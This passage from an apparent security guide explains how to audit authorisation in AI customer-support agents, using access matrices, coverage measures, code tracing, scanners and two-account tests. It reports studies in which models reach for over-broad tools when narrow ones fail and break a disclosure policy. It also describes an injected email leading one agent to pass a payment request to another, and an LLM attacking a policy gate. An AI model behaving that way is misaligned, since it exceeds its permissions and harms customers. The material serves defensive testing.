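The second experiment tested whether models choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones. Automated judges and human reviewers confirmed that any of the six could complete the task. The researchers then made narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, and gave each of 11 models up to five turns.

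Six of the 11 models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an untried narrow one was still available. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Even the models with low rates used broad tools more often after narrow ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five scenarios, but in 13 after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. An agent that looks restrained in testing may therefore start using its spare permissions when the order database is slow.

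Safety training didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but Qwen2.5-7B's use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% of scenarios to 60.7%, while the other model's fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool reduced the problem, though less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed at this problem worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. These tests were also simulations, and every scenario offered both broad and narrow tools, so the rates don't predict how often a deployed agent would face such a choice.

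*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in ten models, including larger and newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When a model was given a skill with written limits and asked to pick tools, it picked at least one outside the smallest sufficient set in 44% to 61% of cases. *SkillScope*, a study of public marketplaces, found that some skills are themselves written to take unnecessary actions.

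Unnecessary calls like these become authorisation gaps when a tool the agent doesn't need can open other people's records and nothing checks whose records the requester may see. Removing the tool prevents this whichever model the company uses. If only some conversations need the tool, the software around the model can offer it only in those. For example, it can leave out the refund tool when a customer opens the chat from a page about delivery times.

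## Writing down who may do what, and measuring coverage

The shop's agent needs permission to refund any order to do its job, so it keeps that permission even after a clean-up of its privileges. Whether a particular refund is right depends on who asks for it, and a tester can judge that only against a written rule.

### Why a test needs a written rule

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define an access-control flaw as a mismatch between two sets of decisions. Let *Q* be all the requests a system could receive. The intended policy *P* gives each request the answer "allow" or "deny", and the system's code gives its own answer, *P*ᵢₘₚₗ. The flaws are the requests that the policy denies and the code allows:

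{*q* ∈ *Q* : *P*(*q*) = deny and *P*ᵢₘₚₗ(*q*) = allow}

A tester can find *P*ᵢₘₚₗ by sending requests and watching what happens. *P* is harder to find because companies rarely document it, and the source code is often the only real specification. But a tester who copies the rules from the code makes *P* equal to *P*ᵢₘₚₗ, and so will find no flaws even if the code has many.

Liu and colleagues also define the opposite mistake, in which the code denies a request that the policy allows. The written rules therefore have to cover the requests an agent should grant as well as those it should refuse.

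### Building the access matrix

An access matrix is a table that states whether each combination of requester, action, object and channel must be allowed or refused. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* describes a simpler matrix for web applications, which lists features against user roles and sometimes adds data as a third dimension. OWASP recommends keeping the matrix in a file that both people and programs can read, so that automated tests can take their expected results from it.

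The data dimension matters a lot for a support agent. OWASP's sample code tests a small message service for three roles, but it always asks for message number 1, so it can detect that a signed-out visitor can delete a message but not that one ordinary user can open another's private message, which is the mistake behind Dana's refund.

Suppose the shop has since given its agent an email inbox and five more tools. The agent can now take eight actions: track a parcel, resend a receipt, cancel an order, look up an order, change a delivery address, issue a refund, change an account's email address and send a password reset link. People can reach it by web chat, email or phone. A requester can be anonymous, signed in as the owner of the order or account, signed in as another customer, or a member of staff. By email or phone, "signed in" means that the customer has passed that channel's identity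 check. Eight actions, four requester states and three channels make 96 cells.

"Owner" and "another customer" describe how the requester is related to the object. Dana is the owner when she asks about her own order and another customer when she asks about order 5302. Some companies need more relations, such as joint account holder or gift recipient.

Here are 12 of the 96 cells, all for web chat:

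| Action | Anonymous | Owner | Another customer | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow if the customer has an open support ticket |
| Issue a refund | Refuse | Allow up to £100, to the original payment method | Refuse | No rule yet |
| Send a password reset link | Allow, but only to the address on file | Allow, but only to the address on file | Allow, but only to the address on file | No rule yet |

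The bottom row shows why a plain "allow" or "refuse" is sometimes not enough. The shop has to let locked-out customers ask for a link without signing in, so the only protection is the condition about the address. A tester working from a plain "allow" in that cell would have passed Instagram's assistant.

Other conditions depend on the amount of money or on how recently the customer proved their identity. The Application Security Verification Standard 5.0 (OWASP, 2025) grades its requirements for web applications from level 1 to level 3. From level 2 upwards, customers must authenticate again in full before changing an email address, a phone number or anything else used in account recovery. The shop can adopt this rule for changes to an account's email address.

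If the team made every condition a separate dimension, three yes-or-no conditions would turn 96 cells into 768. The team can more easily write the condition inside the cell and count the cell as tested only after trying both sides of the condition, for example with refunds of £100 and £101.

Software can enforce rules this specific. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a sample rule that lets a banking agent make one payment within 30 seconds of approval, for one of two stated purposes. The rule also blocks payment to a recipient whose name appears only in untrusted material, such as a document the agent has read.

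### Recovering the rules

Most companies already have rules for these actions, but they are scattered among the website, the API (the interface programs use to access the shop's services) and the help desk. The team can work out the website's rules by opening two test accounts, trying each action on both, and noting what proof the site requires. It should then sign out and try again. An older OWASP guide, *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema (OTG-AUTHZ-002)*, recommends this for every role and every function.

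The API's rules are in its documentation and code. They may be looser than the website's, because a web page can hide a button while the function behind it still accepts requests. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* describes attackers who find administrative functions hidden this way and call them directly.

The help desk's rules take the longest to recover. Some are in manuals, and others are habits that experienced staff have never written down. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the work involved. It tests AI agents on a simulated bank's support library of 698 documents, which cover matters such as identity verification, joint holders' permissions and account closure. The average task needs information from 18.6 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent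 transactions require the agent to cancel it.

A language model can help extract rules from such a library, but somebody has to check them. When Shi and colleagues gave models exactly the documents each task needed, the best one, Claude 4.5 Opus, completed only 39.69% of tasks at the first attempt. Newer models are probably better, and carrying out a whole task is harder than copying down a rule. Even so, leaving out an "unless" can turn a refusal into a permission. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that automated checks built from written policies are correct only if the translation keeps the intended restriction.

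The three sources will sometimes conflict. For example, the shop's website requires customers to re-enter their password before they change an account's email address. The help desk accepts an order number and a postcode for the same change. The API accepts any change sent by the agent's service account.

The API only identifies the program that is connecting, so its behaviour isn't a rule about customers. The website and the help desk do conflict, possibly for a good reason, since nobody should read a password aloud to a stranger. Channels can require different kinds of proof, but the proof should be about equally hard to fake, because attackers choose the channel. An order number and a postcode are much easier to obtain than a password.

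The agent's owner, named in the agent record, should settle the conflict and write down the reason and the date. The auditor shouldn't settle it by taking the majority view. Until the owner decides, the agent should follow the stricter rule, and the auditor should count the cell as having no rule. The decision needs a deadline, because the stricter rule may lock out real customers.

*API 05:2023* advises denying all access by default, so the agent should refuse when a cell has no rule. The cell still counts as having no rule, because no one has decided whether refusing is right. The shop has 12 such cells because it has never decided, for any of the three channels, whether staff may use the customer agent to change delivery addresses, issue refunds, change email addresses or send reset links.

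### Function, object and property

API security specialists sort authorisation failures by how much of the system the missing check should have protected. Auditors can use these categories to see which failures a matrix could detect.

A function-level failure lets someone take an action that their kind of user isn't allowed to take, such as an anonymous visitor obtaining a refund. The team finds these failures in the matrix by comparing requester states for the same action.

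An object-level failure lets someone use a permitted action on an object they aren't authorised to use it on. For example, Dana may ask for refunds, but not for order 5302. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* covers these failures, and the Primary Arms flaw is one of them. The matrix reveals them only if it has separate cells for the object's owner and for another customer.

A property-level failure occurs when an agent lets a requester read or change a field they shouldn't, on an object they are allowed to access. A customer looking up their own order might also see the shop's fraud score for it, or be able to change the price. The 96 cells don't detect this, because "look up an order" is a single action whichever fields the agent reveals. The team should therefore add to each "allow" cell a list of the fields the requester may read or change.

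Agents are especially prone to revealing too much. *API 03:2023* describes interfaces that return a whole record and rely on the customer's app to hide the private parts. Similarly, a support agent's lookup tool often returns everything and relies on the model to leave out what the customer shouldn't see. It is safer for the tool to omit private fields, such as a fraud score, because then the model can't reveal them.

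Instagram's failure doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Anyone may ask for a reset link for any account, so neither the function nor the object was off-limits. The property level is the closest match, because the attacker should not have been able to choose the address.

OWASP's standard requires written rules for access to functions and objects from level 1, and to individual fields from level 2. Only level 3 requires access to depend on the permissions of the person who started the request, rather than those of a service acting for them. The lower levels limit access to "consumers" with explicit permission, and *V8*, the standard's chapter on authorisation, counts servers as consumers. A company could therefore conclude that it meets level 1 if its payments service checks the agent's service account but not Dana's permissions. The level 3 requirement is especially important for agents,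 so an auditor should apply it to them whatever level the company has chosen.

### Three measures of coverage

A team can measure authorisation coverage in three ways, each as a share of the cells in the matrix. Rule coverage is the share with a stated rule. Check coverage is the share whose rule somebody has traced to the code that enforces it. Test coverage is the share the team has tested on the running system.

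The shop's results are as follows. Each action has 12 cells, and the weights in the second column come into use below.

| Action | Weight per cell | Cells with a rule | Cells with a traced check | Cells tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track a parcel | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Resend a receipt | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cancel an order | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Look up an order | 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Change a delivery address | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
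| Issue a refund | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Change an account's email address | 10 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Send a password reset link | 10 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **84** | **72** | **60** |
| **Share of 96 cells** | | **87.5%** | **75%** | **62.5%** |

A report can mislead readers if it gives only one of these figures or uses the word "coverage" without saying which one it means. The shop could truthfully report 87.5% coverage because 84 of its 96 cells have rules, even though it has tested only 60 cells, or 62.5%. Dividing the 60 tested cells by the 84 with rules would give 71.4%, but this leaves out the 12 cases where nobody has made a decision, so the denominator should always be all 96 cells.

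Each measure can detect a problem that the others miss. Tracing can show that a rule exists only on paper or in the model's instructions, with no code to enforce it. In the artificial tests in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), models broke such a rule, an explicit policy on what they could disclose, in 40 of 90 restricted sessions. But a check found by tracing may still fail when it runs, as Meta says its own did, and only a test can show that.

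Tests alone aren't enough either. A model's refusal can hide a missing check, so a cell should count as tested only if the tool call reached the point where the check should be. Zhou and Zhang recommend evaluating both what an agent does and which unauthorised effects remain possible. Similarly, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures security controls in two stages, first predicting from the source code which of an agent's actions a control can check, then observing the running system.

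Coverage is also separate from the results. If ten of the shop's 60 tests had revealed gaps, its test coverage would still be 62.5%.

### Weighting the cells by consequence

The shop's team has tested the four least dangerous actions for everyone on every channel, but the other four only by web chat. Nobody has checked what happens when someone emails the agent to ask for a password reset link, although senders can forge their addresses and the link can let someone take over an account.

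The total doesn't show this because every cell counts equally. If the team had tested every cell except the four for password resets by email, it would have reported 95.8% coverage but could have missed a gap like Instagram's.

One remedy is to give each cell a weight *w* for the harm a failure could do, and to calculate:

weighted coverage = sum of *w* over the covered cells / sum of *w* over all cells

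The shop gives a weight of 1 to actions that do little harm or that it can easily reverse, 3 to those that could cost money or reveal an address, and 10 to those that could hand over an account. The 96 cells have a total weight of 384, of which the 60 tested cells make up 150.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | 87.5% | 79.7% |
| Check coverage | 75% | 48.4% |
| Test coverage | 62.5% | 39.1% |

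The weighted figures better reflect the work left to do, but the weights are judgements. If the shop had given the most serious actions a weight of 100 instead of 10, its weighted test coverage would have been 27%. The team should set the weights before it starts testing, or it will be tempted to choose ones that make the result look better.

A weighted total can hide a serious omission too. If only the four cells for resets by email were untested, the total would still be high, at 89.6%. The shop therefore also needs to require that every cell with a weight of 10 has a rule, a traced check and a test before the audit can pass. The report should name any cells that don't.

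### Grouping cells without hiding a gap

Testing all 96 cells takes time, particularly since the team has to repeat each test. The team can save work by testing one cell from each group of equivalent cells. Cells are equivalent if the same code makes the decision, gets the customer's identity from the same place and applies the same rule.

The shop's refunds meet these conditions. The team has traced refund requests from web chat, email and phone to one ownership check, which gets the customer number from the same place as the order lookup. The lookup tests already cover how each channel identifies the customer. The three web chat refund tests can therefore stand for the same three requester states by email and phone, which adds six cells. The same reasoning adds six for delivery addresses. Test coverage rises from 62.5% to 75%, which the team should report as 60 cells tested directly and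 12 covered by grouping.

Nobody has traced password resets or changes of email address when they are requested by email or phone. They may run through different code, perhaps an older recovery function that the phone system's supplier wrote. Treating these two actions the same way would add another 12 cells and bring test coverage to 87.5% without any new tests, but the existing tests may not cover that code.

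Grouping by action name would have hidden Instagram's gap. If Meta is right about the separate code path, a successful test of another path to the same action would have revealed nothing about the separate one.

Grouping is much safer when software meets a requirement from an older version of OWASP's standard. *Access Control Architecture* calls for every request to go through a single, well-vetted mechanism, to avoid "insecure alternative paths". If a company has built its software that way, one test can reasonably stand for many; otherwise, each path needs its own test.

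Grouping tests by how the model responds to them isn't enough to measure coverage, because two requests that the model treats the same way can reach different code. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) condenses a collection of agent safety tests by having a model write a rule for each test, then repeatedly choosing the rule that makes the agent behave safely in the most remaining tests. This is useful for finding tests that check the same model behaviour.

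The team should test a few grouped cells at random to check its reasoning, and regroup whenever the code behind an action changes. Cells with a weight of 10 are best left ungrouped, because the shop has only 24 of them and a mistake in one could make a customer lose their account.

### Full coverage of a wrong rule

Suppose the shop settles its earlier conflict in favour of the help desk, so that anyone who gives an order number and a postcode by phone may change the account's email address. The team writes the rule down, traces it to a check and tests it thoroughly, and every test passes. But the shop prints both the order number and the postcode on its parcel labels, so anyone who finds a discarded box can take over the buyer's account.

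Software can find some bad rules. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system analyses a policy before a company uses it, and reports combinations of permissions that could let an agent read sensitive data and send it outside. It also finds contradictory rules that prevent a legitimate task. But the researchers acknowledge that neither this analysis nor their other review tools can make up for "an over-permissive policy". The parcel-label rule would probably pass, because it is consistent and only someone who has seen a label would know what is wrong with it.

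People who didn't write the rules should therefore review them, starting with the highest-weight "allow" cells. For each cell, they should list what a stranger would need to qualify and where the stranger could get it. Help-desk staff are good reviewers because they know which questions callers can answer about other people's orders.

A missing row is even harder to notice than a bad rule, because it doesn't lower the test coverage. If the shop deleted password resets and email address changes from its matrix, its coverage would rise from 62.5% to 75%. The auditor should compare the matrix with the tools and channels in the agent record, and add a row for every action the agent can perform, including any the company never meant it to perform.

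## Checking code and configuration for missing checks

Measuring check coverage requires reading the code. An auditor traces each of the agent's tools from the model's output to its effect, such as a refund or an address shown to a customer. On every path, the auditor looks for the line of code that decides whether this requester may act on this object. If nobody can identify that line, the corresponding cell of the access matrix has no traced check.

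### Following a tool to its effect

When the agent calls the shop's refund tool, the call goes from the runtime through the refund function to the payments service. The auditor notes every function on this path, the credentials it uses and where each value comes from. Searching the code for everything that can trigger a refund also helps, because it may reveal a second path that the tool descriptions don't mention, such as an old function that only the phone line uses.

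*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a check in a web application, and they suit agent tools too. The check must use the authenticated caller's identity, apply to the object requested, stop the request when it fails, and be strong enough for the action, since permission to view an order doesn't justify refunding it. On every code path, the check must also come before the action takes effect. For a tool that reads data, that is when the data leaves the function. A lookup tool may therefore load order 5302 before checking that it belongs to Dana, but it must finish the check before it returns anything to the model, which could repeat the details to her.

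The researchers found 112 previously unknown flaws in open-source applications, and only 40 had no check at all. In 41 the check was on the wrong object, in 12 the requester could choose whose rights the code checked, and in nine a failed check didn't stop the request. An auditor who looked only for whether a check existed would have missed nearly two-thirds of the flaws.

One of the flaws let any signed-in user of a business-intelligence platform delete another user's access token if they knew its identifier. The code called a permission function before deleting the token, but it gave that function the caller's user ID as the token's owner, instead of the owner stored in the database, so the function approved every caller.

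### Where the account number comes from

The most useful thing to trace is the value that identifies the requester. Here are two invented versions of a tool that lists a customer's orders:

```
# Unsafe: the model supplies the account number
tool list_orders(account_number):
    return database.orders_for(account_number)

# Safer: the account number comes from the verified session
tool list_orders():
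    account_number = session.verified_account()
    if account_number is missing: refuse
    return database.orders_for(account_number)
```

Nothing Dana types can change whose orders the safer version lists.

A refund tool can't avoid taking an order number from the model, because Dana has to say which order she means. It therefore needs a comparison:

```
tool issue_refund(order_number, amount):
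    customer = session.verified_account()
    order = database.find(order_number)
    if customer is missing or order.owner != customer: refuse
    payments.refund(order, amount)
```

LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* gives the same advice, warning that letting the model control the user ID may create a security risk. In current versions, the application can put the ID in a "runtime context", which LangChain passes to the tools separately from the model's arguments. The auditor still has to find out where the application got the ID. If the application copied it from a field that the customer's browser filled in, the ID is no more trustworthy than one from the model.

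Configuration can also change which identity a tool receives. The JavaScript version of LangChain's software supplies the authenticated user's details in a field that is empty unless the agent runs on LangChain's Agent Server. A developer working on a laptop will find the field empty and may make the tool fall back to a test customer so that it runs. If that fallback reaches the live system, the tool will run without an error but act for the wrong person when the field is empty. Auditors should read the deployed agent's settings as well as its code, and check what each tool does when the requester's identity is missing or a rules file fails to load.

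### Paths through other agents and servers

Some paths pass through a second agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. At each handover, the auditor should check whether the data that the first agent's software sends includes who made the request and what they allowed.

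A path may also end at an MCP server that checks authorisation once and then accepts every later caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* presents MCPAuthChecker, a program that finds such servers. It locates the point where a tool call becomes an action, looks for an authorisation check on the path to it, and makes live calls to test whether an earlier authorisation still works. It classed 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) as insecure because they had no authorisation check or reused an old result. Some of those servers probably have only one user, who can't be confused with anybody else. But on a server that many customers share, finding an authorisation check in the code proves little unless the check applies to the current caller.

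### What the frameworks leave out

Many companies don't write the runtime themselves, so part of the path runs through a framework. In the June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit can limit which tools an agent has, but don't check by default whether the values in each call are authorised.

When a model calls a tool, LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks, which are functions that run alongside the call, but these don't reliably block it. Developers can also require human approval, but they have to add that step themselves. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an error message to the model but raises no security alert, so a security team may never hear about an attacker's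 failed attempts.

Framework makers argue that authorisation is the job of the developers who build on their frameworks. LangChain's *security policy* tells developers to limit permissions and to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way those credentials allow. If a database login can delete data, for example, developers should expect the model to delete some. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a framework as a library and says that the developer who builds on it decides what the finished program may do.

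This is a good argument about the rules themselves, since they differ from shop to shop. But limiting credentials doesn't solve the problem for an agent that has to serve every customer. A framework could also provide a place for the rules and block a sensitive tool from running until the developer has filled it in. A developer who forgot a check would then get an error on the first day.

### ScopeGate's five steps

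Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is the per-call check that blocked the change of payout account in the LangChain experiment. No language model takes part in its decisions. Applied to a refund, its steps are:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate refuses if the company's policy doesn't list the tool.
2. **Allowed values.** It compares each restricted argument with a list of permitted values. If the shop has listed customer 118's orders, a call naming order 5302 fails here.
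3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the limit.
4. **Repeat protection.** Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a unique key supplied by the application. The payments service can then recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. **Default refusal.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every step, and treats any error as a refusal.

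The published procedure needs additions before it would suit a support agent. The policy contains the list of permitted values, and in the experiment it named a single merchant's account. For a shop with thousands of customers, the application would have to load each customer's orders at the start of the conversation. Mellafe Zuvic wants the policy to stay fixed until the conversation ends to prevent tampering, but then ScopeGate would keep applying a permission withdrawn halfway through. The money ceiling applies to each call separately, so it wouldn't stop ten refunds of £100.

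In tests, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 forbidden calls that used tricks such as lookalike letters, invisible characters and misspelt tool names. An earlier version had let one through because its amount was "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number". NaN is never greater than any limit, so a test for amounts above the ceiling looked right but didn't catch it.

Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model attack ScopeGate 40 times, telling the model why each failed attempt had failed. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, nine malformed ones and two legitimate ones, and ScopeGate allowed only the legitimate ones. In a simulated payment service, three models each attempted a forbidden payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every time.

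ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but ten is too few to show that it rarely refuses legitimate customer requests. The Wilson interval for the rate of wrongful refusals runs from 0% to 28%. All the evidence comes from one person, who designed the gate, wrote most of the attacks and tested no production system. The results support the design, which follows long-established security practice, but they don't show how much work it takes to write and maintain the policy for a real company.

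### Why ordinary scanners miss an absent check

A company with hundreds of functions will want software to help review them. The best-known code scanners, such as CodeQL and Semgrep, look for known patterns, and many of their security rules trace data through a program. Such a rule lists the places where outside input enters and the operations it must not reach unchecked. For example, if text from a web form becomes part of a database command, a customer may be able to rewrite the command. This is dangerous in any application, so the same rule works for all of them.

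When an ownership check is missing, the scanner has nothing comparable to follow. In the shop, an order number is supposed to travel from the customer to the database. The code is flawed because it never checks that the order belongs to the customer. Whether it needs that check depends on the shop's policy, and the same code would be correct if everyone were allowed to see every order.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL and Semgrep on 30 publicly reported access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications. Neither tool found any, although Semgrep alone produced 6,398 warnings. CodeQL has a query for requests that name someone else's object, but according to Yang and colleagues it covers only C#.

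Scanners detect more missing checks when given rules that describe what a check looks like in a particular program. Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote such rules for OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. The rules flag a sensitive operation when the surrounding function doesn't call one of the expected guards. Among 18 past reports of missing authorisation, CodeQL's detection rate rose from 0% to 83.3% and Semgrep's from 16.7% to 66.7%. These rates overstate the scanners' performance, because the researchers used some of the reports to write the rules and counted any warning in a file changed by the eventual repair as a detection. On the current version of OpenClaw, only six of 50 sampled warnings were real.

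A shop that routes every protected action through one shared function could write a much simpler rule to flag any tool that doesn't call that function. The rule would catch a forgotten check, but not a call that passes the wrong customer number.

### ABSENTIA reads one route at a time

Duarte and colleagues' own program, also called ABSENTIA, first lists an application's routes, which are the addresses and methods through which outsiders can make requests. For each route, a language model reads the code, writes down the properties that should hold, such as "only the owner can see this invoice", and looks for the code that enforces them. It then tries to describe a request that the application would accept but that would violate one of these properties. If it succeeds, it reports a flaw.

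ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. It still reported two of the 19 after the developers had fixed them, which leaves 17 clear successes. Of the 11 flaws it missed, three were on routes absent from its list. For the other eight, the model had read the right code but didn't report the problem.

A second language model checked a sample of the reports and confirmed 51% of them. A human reviewer who checked some of the same reports was stricter and confirmed 42%. ABSENTIA produced about 77 reports per application, so a team would have to read roughly two for every real problem, with little guidance on which to read first. The median cost per application was $44, and the highest was $316.

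Results also vary between runs. On eight of the smaller applications, a single run found 68% of the known flaws on average. Five runs together found 75%, but only 50% appeared in all five. A single run that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

ABSENTIA was designed for web applications, so a team would use it on the services behind an agent's tools. Its scope excludes abuse of password resets, the action that failed at Instagram. It also checks what an ordinary signed-in user could do, but the payments service may receive requests only from the agent's service account. The reviewer would need to tell the model that this account acts on behalf of customers.

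### A model proposes and a verifier decides

FLINT, the detector that Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, addresses the risk that a language model used as the judge will mistake code that only looks like a check for a real one. The model that missed the token-deletion flaw when first shown the code later cited the useless permission function to justify the deletion.

FLINT is neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines a language model with a conventional program, the verifier, that follows exact rules. The model lists the stored objects that a request can reach and cites the lines of code that protect them. The verifier then traces each value in those lines back to the caller's identity, the request, or the database, and determines whether a suitable check precedes the access on every path. The model can flag an access as suspicious on its own, but FLINT clears an access only if the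 verifier confirms the check.

The researchers found the 112 flaws mentioned earlier in 44 of the 57 applications they searched. They confirmed each flaw with a working attack on their own copy of the application, using two ordinary accounts. On 69 known flaws, averaged by project, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions and 27.2% of the repaired ones. Without FLINT, the same model flagged 46.7% of the vulnerable versions.

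The researchers also tried to deceive the verifier. They fed it 2,926 false claims about checks, then had a model try to get it to clear flawed code. None of these attempts got the final version to clear an access known to be unprotected. But three had succeeded against the first version, and the researchers kept adding rules as they found weaknesses, so a new kind of attack might still work.

FLINT has two drawbacks for a busy team. On five whole applications, it reported a definite problem in 49% of the functions that handle requests. It ranks its reports, but of the 24 in its highest category, the researchers judged that nine were not problems and seven had little impact. It also assumes the application has identified the caller correctly, so it would not catch an impostor like the one in the ServiceNow case.

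General-purpose coding agents did better than FLINT at telling vulnerable code from repaired code. FLINT flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repaired one for 62.8% of the known flaws. Using the same model, Claude Code did so for 79.6% and Codex CLI for 74.3%. Duarte and colleagues' plain agent found only three of 30 flaws, but it used a different model and had a broader task. Yang and colleagues pointed the agents at one function and asked about its access control, while Duarte and colleagues asked theirs to audit a whole application. Their agent stopped after an average of 59 of its 200 permitted turns. When they gave the same model one route at a time, without ABSENTIA's search for broken properties, it found 18 of the 30.

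A support agent usually has few enough tools to make this practical. The shop's team could give a coding agent the code and access matrix rows for one tool, and ask it to name the line that enforces each refusal. A person can then check each line against the four conditions. Supplying the matrix should help because the coding agent won't have to infer the policy, though neither study tested this.

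### Agent Audit and AgentLens

Both of these programs were built for AI agents, but they look mainly for flaws other than missing authorisation checks. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that reads Python code and MCP server configuration files without running anything. It recognises functions that developers have marked as tools, follows data from their arguments to dangerous operations, and searches for exposed passwords and excessive permissions. A scan takes about a second.

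Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws in a test set its developers had assembled and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep found ten of the flaws. The set covers code injection, leaked credentials and unsafe configuration, but does not test whether a tool checks the requester's rights to an object. Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function and searches JavaScript and TypeScript in much less depth. It rates a tool as less suspicious when the tool checks an argument's type or passes the argument safely to the database, but these good practices would not stop Dana's refund.

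*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines code reading with execution. The tool needs the agent's code, prompts and configuration, and a runnable copy of the agent. It maps the agent's components, marks possible weaknesses and existing defences, and identifies paths from outside input to dangerous operations. For each path, a language model writes an attack as a conversation of up to five turns, and AgentLens runs it to see whether it works.

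In five open-source coding agents, it followed 70 paths and confirmed 44 flaws, taking about 40 minutes per agent. It also found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw with no false alarms. The underlying model alone found at most two.

Lv and colleagues compared the two programs on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and on the coding agent Aider. AgentLens found 11 confirmed flaws in Langflow and eight in Aider, while Agent Audit found none in Langflow and three in Aider. The comparison counted only flaws that the researchers could confirm, which may partly explain why Agent Audit did so much worse than its 40 out of 42 would suggest. For instance, Agent Audit had reported dummy keys in test files as leaked credentials, and these didn't count. Each program also did best in its own developers' tests.

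AgentLens's results provide little evidence about authorisation gaps in customer service. Of the 12 flaws it found that have public catalogue entries, six are code injection and none is classed as missing authorisation. AgentLens confirms a flaw only if the attack succeeds when run, so it can fail to report a missing check if the model declines the request.

### Choosing a tool

Other programs focus on MCP servers. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, which helps with excess privilege by listing the risky things a server can do and suggesting how to restrict them. SCAN-MCP, from *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), looks for dangerous combinations of tools and tries to confirm them in an isolated environment. Its developers applied it to 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Of the MCP programs, MCPAuthChecker comes closest to checking whether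 the current caller has authorisation.

If a support agent has only a few tools, the best way to start is by tracing each tool by hand, with a coding agent's help. The larger detectors are more useful for the services behind the tools, which may contain hundreds of functions.

| Tool | Use it for | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL or Semgrep, standard rules | Injection and other flaws that follow data | Misses nearly all absent ownership checks |
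| CodeQL or Semgrep, custom rules | Functions that don't call a known guard | Many false alarms (44 of 50 on OpenClaw); misses guards that check the wrong person or object |
| Coding agent, one function at a time | An agent's own tools | Flagged 12% to 23% of repaired code; may accept a check that only looks right |
| ABSENTIA | Web services with many routes | Missed 11 of 30 known flaws; about half its reports are wrong; results vary between runs |
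| FLINT | Web services in Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript or Python | Flagged 27% of repaired code; misses data accesses the model doesn't list, and false identities |
| Agent Audit | A quick scan of Python agents and MCP settings | Doesn't look for ownership checks; reports some flaws that nobody can trigger |
| AgentLens | Attack paths in an agent the team can run | Few false alarms; misses gaps that the model's refusals hide |
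| MCPAuthChecker | MCP servers that several callers share | May flag servers meant for one user |
| mcp-sec-audit | Excess privilege on MCP servers | Lists what a server can do, not whether it checks each call |
| SCAN-MCP | Risky combinations of MCP tools | Unconfirmed reports need review; a single tool with no ownership check may not stand out |

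## Testing the running agent

The team now has a matrix of rules and, for many cells, the line of code that should enforce the rule. Next, the team makes the forbidden requests to the running agent and checks whether it carries them out.

### The two-account test

Suppose the shop's team creates two test customers, A and B, and gives each a few orders, a delivery address and a mailbox that the team controls. In every private field of B's records, the team also puts a marker, a value that appears nowhere else in the shop's systems. B's delivery note might read "heron 4471", and B's order 7002 might cost £61.37. If "heron 4471" turns up in A's chat window, the team knows that B's data has leaked and which field it came from.

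The team then works through the matrix one cell at a time:

1. Save a copy of both customers' records and empty the test mailboxes.
2. Sign in as A, start a new conversation and ask in plain words for an action on B's records, such as "Please refund order 7002 as store credit."
3. Compare both customers' records with the saved copy. Read the log of tool calls and every email or text message the system sent.
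4. Restore the records and make the same request about one of A's own orders. This one should succeed.
5. Do the same for the other actions, requester states and channels. If a rule has a condition, test both sides of it.

To test password resets, the tester signs out, asks the agent for B's reset link and gives an email address that isn't on B's account. The agent should send the link only to B's mailbox.

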